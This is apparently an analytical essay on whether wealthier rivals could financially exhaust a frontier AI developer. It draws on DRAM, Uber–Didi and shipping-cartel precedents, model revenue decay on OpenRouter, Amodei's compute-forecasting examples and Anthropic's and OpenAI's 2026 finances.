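Rivals' spending contributed to the overbuilding that caused much of the fall in memory-chip prices. The recession, the yen and the floods made the fall worse. The rivals' investment helped to bankrupt Qimonda and Elpida, both by adding to the glut and by leaving them with higher costs than their competitors, but it looks more like ordinary competition than predation.

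Elpida's factories did not disappear either. The American chipmaker Micron bought the company for $2.5 billion, less than half of what Elpida owed. Venkatesh and Abbott reported in *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market* that $1.75 billion of this would go to creditors in interest-free instalments over seven years. Micron had been the fourth-largest DRAM maker and Elpida the third, so the purchase left three main producers and put Micron in second place, according to CDRinfo's *Micron Buying Elpida For $750M*. Samsung now faced a stronger competitor than Elpida had been. But Micron hoped the merger would steady supply, and with fewer companies deciding when to build, another ruinous glut was less likely.

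### Uber and Didi in China

Uber fought its Chinese rival Didi Kuaidi (later Didi Chuxing) mainly with subsidies that paid drivers extra and kept fares low. In January 2016 Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, said Didi was spending as much as $80 million a week, or $4 billion a year. He claimed that Uber was spending less per trip and had "a larger balance sheet", according to *War of words among China ride-share rivals* (2016). A month later he said Uber was losing more than $1 billion a year in China, though it was profitable in the United States. Uber confirmed the figure, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber losing $1 billion a year to compete in China* (2016).

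Didi had almost 80% of the market and Uber 11%, according to International Business Times' *Uber Losing $1B A Year In China To Increase Market Share*. In ride-hailing, size reduces the subsidy a company needs, even if it is also a handicap in a price war, as McGee's reasoning implies. More drivers mean shorter waits, which attract riders, and more riders keep the drivers busy. In Business Travel News Europe's *Uber losing 1bn a year in China*, a Didi spokesperson said that smaller competitors had to "bleed subsidies" because they had too few drivers and riders.

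Even Kalanick's figures imply that Didi spent less per percentage point of the market than Uber lost, about $50 million a year compared with more than $90 million. The comparison is rough because losses and subsidies are not the same thing, but a lower estimate of Didi's spending would only widen the gap.

Neither company was close to running out of money. Didi had raised $3 billion at a valuation of $16.5 billion, according to Quartz, and its backers included Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies. Uber's Chinese business had just raised more than $1 billion. Cendrowski (2016) thought, in *Uber Has a Very Rich Enemy in China*, that reports of Uber's losses had paid too little attention to its opponent's wealth. Each side had reason to believe it could outlast the other, and such beliefs can prolong a war of attrition.

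The spending war between Uber and Didi ended in August 2016, when Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in a merger worth $35 billion. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, acknowledged that neither company had ever made a profit in China. Uber could have paid for another year, but it no longer expected to close the gap in market share, and the sale gave it a stake in the merged company. Didi's spending succeeded in driving Uber out, but Didi had to share the gains with Uber, so it benefited less than if Uber had gone bankrupt.

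### Which companies richer rivals attack

Famous cases like the chip makers and Uber can mislead. A better test would include companies that richer rivals could have attacked but left alone. Scott Morton (1997), in *Entry and Predation*, found such a set of companies in British shipping.

Between 1879 and 1929, British shipping lines formed cartels on the routes to South Africa, India and the Far East. The members agreed on prices, schedules and market shares. When a new line arrived, the cartel could admit it or cut prices to drive it away. The cartels and price wars were legal, so the members wrote about them openly. In minutes from 1903, one group planned low rates "with the idea of specially punishing Strick", a line trying to enter.

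Scott Morton collected 47 cases of shipping lines entering a cartel's market, 14 of which led to price wars. A typical war lasted about three months and halved prices. Six of the 14 lines that faced a price war left, and the other eight joined the cartel. The cartels fought eight of the 14 entrants that were less than five years old, but only six of the 33 older ones. After allowing for the entrant's size and the state of trade, she estimated that a young line was about 36 percentage points more likely to face a price war.

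Young lines had usually spent their money on ships and had little cash left. Most of their managers had long experience in shipping, so inexperience does not explain the difference. An unexpected fall in demand does not explain it either, because it would have hurt old and new lines alike. The result is the most direct evidence that companies with money choose to fight rivals that are short of cash.

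The sample is small, though, and Scott Morton had to use the lines' age and size as substitutes for their bank balances. Government subsidies and long-term cargo contracts, which should have helped newcomers hold out longer, had no clear effect. Social status also mattered. Using the same records, Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that cartels were 40% less likely to attack newcomers whose owners had high social status.

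In *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?*, Chevalier (1995) studied American supermarket chains that had been through a leveraged buyout (LBO), in which the buyer borrows most of the purchase price and the company ends up with the debt. After the buyout, prices rose in places where the chain's rivals were also heavily indebted. Where the rivals were few and had little debt, prices fell and indebted chains left. So for a chain's debt to start a price war, its rivals also needed the money to fight and a large enough share of the market to gain from winning.

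A companion study, *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier, 1995), found that the announcement of a chain's buyout raised the market value of its local rivals. Other chains were also more likely to open or expand in places where many of the existing stores had been through buyouts. Investors and competitors both seem to have regarded an indebted chain as an easier opponent. But these patterns in prices, share values and store openings do not show what the rivals intended. A chain that was already doing badly in a city might have left even without pressure from rivals.

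Scott Morton cites similar findings from other industries. The telephone company Southern Bell priced below cost where it faced rival networks, and by 1913 it had driven out or merged with most of them. Financially healthy disk drive makers charged less for the products that competed most closely with those of weak firms. American Tobacco started price wars with its larger rivals, apparently to make them cheaper to buy. This last kind of price war ends in a purchase, as Uber's did, so the attacker doesn't have to bankrupt anyone.

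Cash can also help a company that never starts a price war. In *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, Fresard (2010) tested whether companies with more cash than their rivals went on to gain market share. Successful companies both win customers and accumulate cash, so a simple comparison would prove little. Fresard instead used two methods. In the first, he used only the differences in cash that were related to the amount of physical assets, such as buildings and machinery, that a company owned. These assets affect how easily a company can borrow, and therefore how much cash it keeps, but he argued that they should not otherwise affect its market share. In the second, he studied industries just after large cuts in import tariffs, when foreign competition suddenly increased and companies had to respond with the cash they already had.

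Both methods showed that cash-rich companies gained at their rivals' expense. Across 105 product markets, a company with one standard deviation more cash relative to its rivals increased its market share by 2.9% over the next two years. That is a proportional gain, so a company with 20% of the market would rise to about 20.6%. The effect was stronger when rivals were financially weak, and twice as large in competitive markets as in concentrated ones. Frontier AI is a concentrated market, so these results suggest that having more cash than a rival helps but would rarely be decisive by itself.

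### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Several conditions made it easier to exhaust a rival in these industries, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers treat the products as interchangeable | DRAM | Partly |
| Supply exceeds demand | DRAM | Not yet |
| The target's equipment has few other uses | DRAM | Mostly no |
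| The target depends on outside money | Qimonda, young shipping lines, indebted supermarkets | Yes for OpenAI, no for Google or Meta |
| Nobody provides new funding | Qimonda; Didi and Uber had willing backers | No |
| The attackers are few, or share the cost | Supermarkets, shipping | No |
| Newcomers and substitutes stay out | Shipping | Partly |

Many business customers can switch AI models quickly, which puts pressure on prices. But models differ in what they can do, and customers will pay more for a better one. A developer can therefore respond to a rival's price cut by improving its model, whereas a DRAM maker could compete on little besides price.

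Demand is the largest difference between AI and these cases. Compute was so scarce in 2026 that Alphabet paid SpaceX far more than the usual price for it, while the DRAM makers failed during a severe glut of memory. Growing demand also gives companies a reason to avoid price wars. The shipping cartels Scott Morton studied were less likely to start one when trade on their route was expanding, probably because low prices then meant giving up more profit.

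A DRAM factory is useful for little except making memory, so its owner will keep it running as long as prices cover materials, power and wages, even if they will never repay the cost of construction. This is why memory prices could stay so low for so long. The owner of AI chips can rent them to another company, which makes it easier to scale back and makes bankruptcy less likely. Ships were also easy to move, so a shipping line that lost a price war could send its fleet to another route. This may have made it easier for the cartels to drive out competitors.

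OpenAI most resembles the young shipping lines, because it has committed its money to equipment and has to keep raising more. So far investors have continued to fund it, as they did Didi and Uber. A government that considered AI strategically important might also support it, as Japan's did Elpida. Qimonda, however, became insolvent about a month after its rescue was announced. Two of the missing conditions, excess supply and a shortage of funding, could also occur together. If customers bought much less AI than developers expected, the industry would have too much compute, and investors would have a reason to stop funding it.

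Members of the shipping cartels shared the cost of a fight by paying each other compensation. American AI developers that agreed to share the cost of ruining a competitor would almost certainly break antitrust law. Without such an agreement, each developer has reason to leave the fight to the others.

The cartels also protected their routes after a price war by promising customers a refund, usually 10% of six months' freight charges. They paid it only if the customer stayed loyal for those six months and the following six to nine. Anthropic's discounts for businesses that sign multi-year contracts could have a similar, though weaker, effect. The cartels had less control where customers had an alternative. Many independent cargo ships without fixed schedules, known as tramps, passed through Singapore with empty space, and Scott Morton notes that the cartel there was unstable and much less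 successful than the others. Open-weight models could give AI customers a similar alternative. They are usually some months behind the frontier, as tramps were slower than the cartels' ships, but many customers would switch to them if the surviving developers raised prices far enough.

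## How quickly a model loses its revenue to newer rivals

A developer that is running out of cash could stop training new models and live on sales of the ones it has. For the invented developer with $200 million of sales, stopping turned a second-year operating loss of $70 million into a profit of $90 million. But that calculation assumes that sales hold up. Customers compare an old model with its rivals, so its revenue can fall as better ones come out, even though it works as well as it did at release.

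### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly models lose revenue to newer rivals on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from almost every developer. It calculates each model's weekly revenue from February 2024 to October 2026 by multiplying the number of tokens, or fragments of text, the model processed by its list price.

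The data cover individual model versions. A version is one set of trained parameters with its own release date, name and price, so an update counts as a new version even if it keeps the family name. A version counted as "frontier" if its benchmark results on release put it in the top tenth of all versions then available. Sixty-two frontier versions stayed in the data for at least 26 weeks.

Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the decline is measured from its fourth week. From then, the median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in twelve weeks, three-quarters in twenty weeks, and about 96% in a year. Other reasonable definitions of the frontier give a half-life of 10 to 14 weeks, and other ways of measuring the decline put the yearly loss at 91% to 97%.

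OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18% of the marketplace's revenue, but its share was below 1% a year after its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a share of more than 80% in early 2025. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, though its price never changed.

Developers keep selling old versions long after most of the revenue has gone. They typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months, when its share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak and it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace.

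### Who takes the revenue

The timing of rival releases is weak evidence of whether rivals cause the decline. A version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, but it also fell by about 21% in the few months without one. Zhang and colleagues examined four leading models and found that other developers released between 48 and 74 comparable or better models during each one's life.

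The paper instead works out which products gained the share that each version lost. Its baseline is versions at least six months old whose prices had not changed, and it assumes that customers' opinion of these versions stayed the same. Any fall in the baseline's share then had to come from better alternatives, so the paper divides that fall among the products that were gaining. By this method, newer versions from other developers took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

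The four-fifths figure depends on how old the yardstick versions must be. It stays between 76% and 90% for minimum ages from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% for a minimum of a year, which few versions meet. If customers prefer to stay with a developer they already use, that developer's own new versions account for about a third of the loss, though rivals still account for more.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied the same marketplace but found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took customers from older Sonnets and had little effect on other developers' models. They looked at what happened around particular releases, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over many developers and a full year, so both findings could be right. When customers move to a developer's own next model, the developer keeps the revenue. If it pauses training,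 those customers may stay longer with the old model or leave for a rival.

### The decay formula

Zhang and colleagues also explain the speed of the decline with a simple model of how customers choose. Each customer tends to pick the most capable version for its price, with some variation in taste. If one version stands still while the alternatives improve, its share falls at the rate

θ × (1 − s) × g

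where θ (theta) is the sensitivity of demand to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is the yearly growth in the capability of its rivals. The term (1 − s) appears because a version loses customers only to other products.

The paper measures capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the models on sale differ. It estimates θ at 2.74, so a version one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price sells about fifteen times as much. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6% of the market, leaving 98.4% to other products. The continuous rate of loss is therefore 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78 a year. At that rate, a share halves every thirteen weeks, and about 6% of it remains after a year. The formula's result is within a tenth of the loss to other products that the paper measures separately.

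A large developer would lose market share a little more slowly. Suppose a developer with 27% of the market, about the average for the three leading developers on OpenRouter, stops releasing models while its rivals continue. Under the same model of demand, its share would halve in about sixteen weeks and fall to about 2% after a year. In practice, customers take some weeks to switch, so the decline would start later.

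If nobody's models improved, g would be zero and nobody would lose share this way. But if every company selling closed models stopped improving them while open-weight and other alternatives improved at the frontier's usual pace, the formula implies that each of them would still lose about 41% of its share in a year. The loss might be smaller, since open-weight developers could slow down with nobody ahead to learn from. However, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

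A richer developer can therefore put a poorer one in financial difficulty just by repeatedly releasing better models, without starting a price war. The poorer developer must either pay to train new models or lose most of its customers.

### Programming, role-play and translation

A frontier version loses share much faster in some uses than in others. Its share of programming, which accounts for half the classified traffic on OpenRouter, halves in nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes 29 weeks to halve. Its share of translation showed no decline during the first year.

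Customers who use models for programming are the most sensitive to capability, with a θ of about 3.0, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 for most other uses. A coding agent fails if its model makes a serious mistake, so switching to a better model is worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues also found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people use much less capable ones for role-play and translation.

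On average, the formula matched the decline across twelve uses well, including for versions released after the period Zhang and colleagues used to estimate θ. Translation was the clear exception. The formula gives it a half-life of about five months, but customers kept adopting a new version for most of its first year, which may hide a later decline. By 2026 the average token in translation went to a version 25 weeks old, compared with nine weeks in programming. A developer with many translation customers could keep earning revenue from an old model for longer, but translation is less than 1% of the marketplace's classified traffic.

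### When a smaller share earns the same money

A developer covers its costs from revenue, which can hold steady in a fast-growing market even as market share collapses. Suppose one version of a model has 10% of a market worth $100 million a year, so it earns $10 million. A year later its share has fallen to 0.8%, but it would still earn $10 million a year if the market had grown to $1.25 billion.

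| Market a year later | Version's yearly revenue, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.8 | −92% |
| Three times as large | 2.4 | −76% |
| 4.5 times as large | 3.6 | −64% |
| Twelve times as large | 9.6 | −4% |

The last row is close to what happened on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Excluding versions that developers had withdrawn by the end of that year, the median version earned only 8% less at the end than near the start, or 39% less under a different definition of the frontier.

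OpenRouter has grown much faster than the developers. OpenAI's total revenue grew at an annualized rate of about 3 times, and Anthropic's at about 4.5 times, as in the middle rows. Zhang and colleagues estimated that in a market growing at that pace, a version's revenue would fall by 67% to 78% in its first year.

Suppose the invented developer's sales are running at $200 million a year when it stops training, and then fall steadily by 78% over the next twelve months. It would sell about $103 million during the year. At a 60% gross margin, and after $30 million of other costs, its operating profit would be $32 million instead of $90 million. By the end of the year its gross profit would be running at $26 million a year, too little to cover those other costs. If it had committed to its inference capacity, the losses would start sooner.

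Rapid market growth can hide this weakness from investors. A developer with an ageing model may report steady sales for months while losing market share. If demand then grows more slowly than expected, its revenue drops quickly, and investors become more cautious just as it needs their money.

Because each version has a short life, it must also sell well almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a version repays its development cost only if its annualised revenue a month after launch is 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. This assumes a 60% gross margin and a market growing about as fast as the two companies' revenue. Under these assumptions, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would need about $3 billion in annualised revenue at that point. With no market growth, it would need more than $4 billion.

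### Cheaper capability without price cuts

Developers rarely change a model's list price after release. Customers pay less over time for a given level of capability because new models offer more for the same money. Economists measure this decline with a quality-adjusted price, which tracks what customers would pay for a model of constant quality.

Zhang and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of inference fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with wide uncertainty, and found no fall in the last six months. Part of the gap probably comes from the different dates, and part from Zhang and colleagues giving more weight to heavily used models.

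Other researchers report much faster price falls because they follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this price falls five- to tenfold a year. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whose work Zhu summarises, estimated that the cost of completing a task falls about thirteenfold a year. Zhu could not confirm a fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, but had data on only a few of the models Emberson and Roodman used. The price of the cheapest model matters most to a customer who needs a fixed level of quality, while the slower estimates describe the whole market.

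A developer that stopped training could try to keep its customers by cutting its price in line with these falls. If it charges $1 for work that costs 40 cents to serve, a 71% cut takes the price to 29 cents, which is below cost. At Zhu's rate, the price would be 60 cents after one year and 36 cents, also below cost, after two. Better chips and software would lower the cost of serving the old model too, so the developer might last longer, but its margin would shrink unless those savings kept pace with the price cuts.

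### Customers who find it harder to leave

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by changing a name in their code, and many chose the marketplace for that reason. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimated that half of the adjustment to a new release takes about five and a half weeks.

The decline comes from applications switching to newer models, not from the failure of applications that used older ones. The 277 applications in the study's records replaced old versions with new ones at close to the marketplace's overall rate. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace.

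These data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. They have to test a new model before relying on it, and some have promised Anthropic a minimum spend. In Demirer and colleagues' records of business customers of Microsoft's cloud, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model. This could be a sign of loyalty, but the records would show the same pattern if firms moved all their work to a new model every few months.

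Some customers stay with a model after newer rivals appear. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, by the investment firm a16z, argues from OpenRouter data that the first customers to find a model that solves their problem can be more loyal than later ones. A developer that stopped training new models might keep these early customers, but it would struggle to attract new ones.

The marketplace data also leaves out consumer apps, OpenAI's best-known business. Zhang and colleagues expect a model version to lose traffic at least as fast in those apps, because developers usually make each new model the default. But the developer controls that change. If OpenAI stopped releasing models, ChatGPT would keep its old default, and we can't tell from the marketplace data how soon users would leave for another app.

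OpenAI's finances in 2025 give a rough idea of how quickly newer rivals take a model's revenue. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that during the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, everything the company sold, including ChatGPT, brought in $6 billion and cost $4 billion to serve. The $2 billion left over was much less than the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

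Yet OpenAI's monthly revenue rose from about $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion at the end of the year. OpenAI was still releasing new models, so this does not show what would happen if it paused, but its customers evidently did not leave as soon as a rival moved ahead. The marketplace's rate of decline therefore probably overstates how quickly OpenAI's consumer business would lose revenue. It is likely to be more accurate for a developer that sells mainly to programmers. Sevilla and colleagues describe Anthropic's strategy as focused on code, which would make a pause especially risky for it.

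### What a developer keeps

A developer's spending also pays for things that outlast any single version of a model, such as data, training methods and partly trained models. To estimate how long the advantage from these lasts, Zhang and colleagues examined 47 cases in which a release improved a developer's position relative to the leading group. They estimated that the advantage shrank by roughly 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than a model version loses revenue share. The estimate is imprecise, and one version of it is consistent with any rate from 16% to 76%.

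Anthropic had the largest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, and it kept that position by replacing its models. Its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's.

The developers in these data all kept training, so the estimate may not apply to one that stops. Its researchers might leave, and its methods would become outdated.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on versions each year only replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how they split their spending between versions and longer-lasting know-how. In 2025, each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released that year. Some of the rest presumably helped with later models, and some went on experiments that led nowhere.

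## Ordering compute before the revenue exists

A model loses most of its revenue to newer ones within about a year, so a developer has to keep training replacements. It also has to arrange the compute for them a year or two ahead, because data centres take that long to build or reserve. A developer that orders compute at the end of 2026 is guessing what its customers will spend in 2028, and it may have to pay for the compute even if the guess is wrong. Ordering too much can bankrupt it even if no rival is trying to, although rivals' spending makes it harder to order cautiously.

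### Amodei's $100 billion example

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He imagined a developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for training and half for inference. Each dollar of inference compute supports three dollars of sales, so the inference half brings in $150 billion. After paying for all its compute, the developer makes $50 billion before salaries and other costs.

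The developer chooses how much compute to buy, but its customers determine how much of it goes to inference. Suppose they spend only $80 billion. Serving them takes about $27 billion of compute, which leaves $73 billion for research. The bill is still $100 billion, so the developer loses $20 billion. It will probably train a better model than it had planned, because it has nearly 50% more research compute, but it still has to find another $20 billion to pay its suppliers.

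| Revenue, $ billion | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 |
| 150 (as planned) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 80 | 27 | 73 | −20 |

Amodei concluded that developers profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. A very profitable year can therefore be bad for the next model. At $210 billion of revenue, the developer earns more than twice the planned profit but has only $30 billion of compute for research.

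He also told Patel that the developer would be unprofitable if demand fell short of the plan. But by his own numbers, revenue could fall by a third, to $100 billion, before the developer lost money.

### Profitable models in a loss-making company

A developer can also lose money when its forecast is right. In another of Amodei's examples, a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion this year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

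Whether the company makes a profit depends on how fast its training budget grows. The old model leaves $3 billion after serving costs, so the company would make a profit if the next model cost less than three times as much as the old one. Amodei estimated that the compute the industry builds was growing about threefold a year. If training budgets grew at that rate, the company in his example would break even. He expects the growth to level off eventually, because compute cannot outgrow the economy forever.

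Patel objected that the company has to build the next model, because without it the company would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Calling each model profitable may also leave out much of the cost of the research behind it, as Sevilla and colleagues estimate it would for GPT-5.

### One year late

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Amodei considered what would happen if he counted on two more years of that growth. Revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so he could order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could keep the company from going bankrupt.

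The more compute a developer orders relative to its forecast revenue, the smaller the forecasting error it can survive. In his $100 billion example, the developer could earn a third less than it forecast and still break even. Here the order equals all of the expected revenue, so earning a fifth less means losing $200 billion in the first year, with four more years of payments to come.

When revenue is growing this fast, a small mistake about timing can cause a very large loss. Suppose a developer with $15 billion of revenue expects tenfold growth and places the $100 billion order. If revenue grows only fivefold, it takes in $75 billion and loses $25 billion. If the growth comes a year late and revenue stays at $15 billion, it loses $85 billion, more than five times its sales. Even though the developer would have been right about the technology, it would need outside funding to cover that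 year's bills.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a demand scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That means it tries to order an amount of compute it could still pay for if demand were weaker than in about nine in ten of the scenarios it considers.

### The risk of ordering too little

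Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and being unprepared when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived. He and Amodei disagree partly because their companies' finances differ. Meta can pay for a mistake out of its advertising income, while Anthropic in early 2026 would have had to ask investors to cover it.

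Patel, too, pressed Amodei on why he was not buying far more compute, given how soon he expected AI to match a "country of geniuses". Amodei replied that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that a company that had bought that much would go bankrupt if the breakthrough came in 2028 instead. He also argued that research compute has diminishing returns, because a model's performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to train it. Raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by only 1.4, and the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

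Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some idea of what caution costs. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring annualised revenue to about $100 billion, roughly the tenfold growth that Amodei had been unwilling to count on. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts that quarter. In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it acknowledged that this compute cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the compute had cost half as much, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of a loss of $567 million.

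Anthropic could easily afford that loss. A developer that orders too little compute pays more for some of it and turns some customers away, but it can order more the next year, while ordering far too much may bankrupt it. This is a good reason for a company without other income to lean towards ordering less. But if it orders so little that serving customers takes up the compute it needs for research, its models fall behind and it loses the revenue that was supposed to pay for the next order.

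### How a rival makes the same forecast riskier

Suppose rivals start training larger models, so the developer in Amodei's example needs $70 billion of research compute to keep up instead of $50 billion. It still expects $150 billion of revenue but has to order $120 billion of compute in total.

| Research needed to keep up, $ billion | Compute ordered | Planned profit | Shortfall it can absorb |
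|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 70 | 120 | 30 | 20% |
| 100 | 150 | 0 | None |

The developer makes the same forecast in every row. Because of its rivals' spending, an error it could have absorbed might now bankrupt it. Its rivals face the same pressure, so all the developers may end up with larger bills without changing who is ahead.

Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute was much more useful than $300 billion. Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. His answer implies that a cautious developer can sometimes win by letting a reckless one fail. That would happen only if the cautious developer kept its models good enough in the meantime and the reckless one had overestimated demand.

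Several developers may also be counting on the same customers. Suppose two developers each expect $150 billion in revenue and order $100 billion of compute, but their customers have only $200 billion to spend between them. If the developers split that revenue equally, both break even. If one wins $120 billion, the other takes in $80 billion and loses $20 billion. The winner's spending helped cause that loss by drawing away customers, but it would not count as predation if the winner would have bought the same compute anyway to serve those customers.

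### Anthropic's losses and its commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed bets of this kind, but their accounts look very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half |
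| Compute to the end of 2030 | $856 billion planned in July | $452 billion, nearly all compute, under signed contracts |

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but its operating loss was only about $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from the rise in the value of its notes. In *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, a Chinese comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, 吕 (2026) attributes about $72 billion of the first-half loss to revaluing notes and similar financing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the same kind of charge made up most of that quarter's $23.3 billion net loss. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted into shares already, so these charges should largely stop.

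Even the operating loss included a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Nolan reported that, excluding this charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. The 15% figure replaces the 11% that circulated before the company published its full results.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. It then received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). That gives it about $264 billion, before fees and anything it has earned or spent since September. The lower figure of $81.3 billion from its first day of trading excluded the private sale and the extra shares that the offering's banks had an option to buy. The private buyers included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft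 and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which profit from demand for AI compute.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger. The prospectus put them at $895.4 billion on 2 November and, after another amendment, at $900.9 billion on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The article also reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

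Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity it ordered. However, it pays only as they deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so if a data centre opens late, the payments for it also start late.

The $70.7 billion due over twelve months is three to four times Anthropic's annualized spending in the first half of 2026. According to 吕, Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in that half, compared with about $7.3 billion in all of 2025. Herrera and Kahn's figures for serving customers and developing models add up to $12.1 billion.

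Runway in the ordinary sense doesn't apply to Anthropic, because it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. A better test is how long it could pay for its commitments if growth stopped. Assume that revenue stays at its third-quarter pace, about $68 billion a year, until the end of 2030, and that Anthropic spends $20 billion a year, about twice the first half's pace, on everything except compute. It would then take in $288 billion and pay out $537 billion, which would use up $248 billion and leave about $16 billion at the end of 2030. If even a tenth of the payments outside the stated total fell due before then, they would use up that $16 billion.

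If revenue instead fell to half its third-quarter pace and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money in about three years, in the autumn of 2029. To cover all these costs from sales, it needs average revenue of about $126 billion a year, a level it would pass within two quarters at its recent rate of growth. Its commitments are therefore dangerous mainly if growth ends very soon or customers leave, and funding from the stock market has given it several years to see whether either happens.

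### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI's losses, by contrast, use up cash. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI融资遭遇“拦路虎”!200亿美元难以到位，1.25万亿美元估值遭投资者质疑* (2026). These appear to be adjusted figures that exclude pay in shares, since Dina gives about $13.5 billion for the third quarter with it included. OpenAI's finances are still improving, because the adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

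It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, The Information reported. That implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. In 2027 it expects to burn another $40 billion while revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, estimated roughly by adding its revenue to its cash burn. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion.

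OpenAI's plans have also grown. In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion, and in July it raised this to $856 billion (Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Yet over the same period its projected cash burn through 2030 fell to $278 billion. Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, reported that OpenAI expects revenue to grow tenfold. OpenAI can plan to buy more compute and burn less cash only if it expects much more revenue from its customers, so the revised plan depends even more on the revenue forecast. Unlike Anthropic's total, though, the $856 billion is a spending plan, parts of which OpenAI may be able to cancel.

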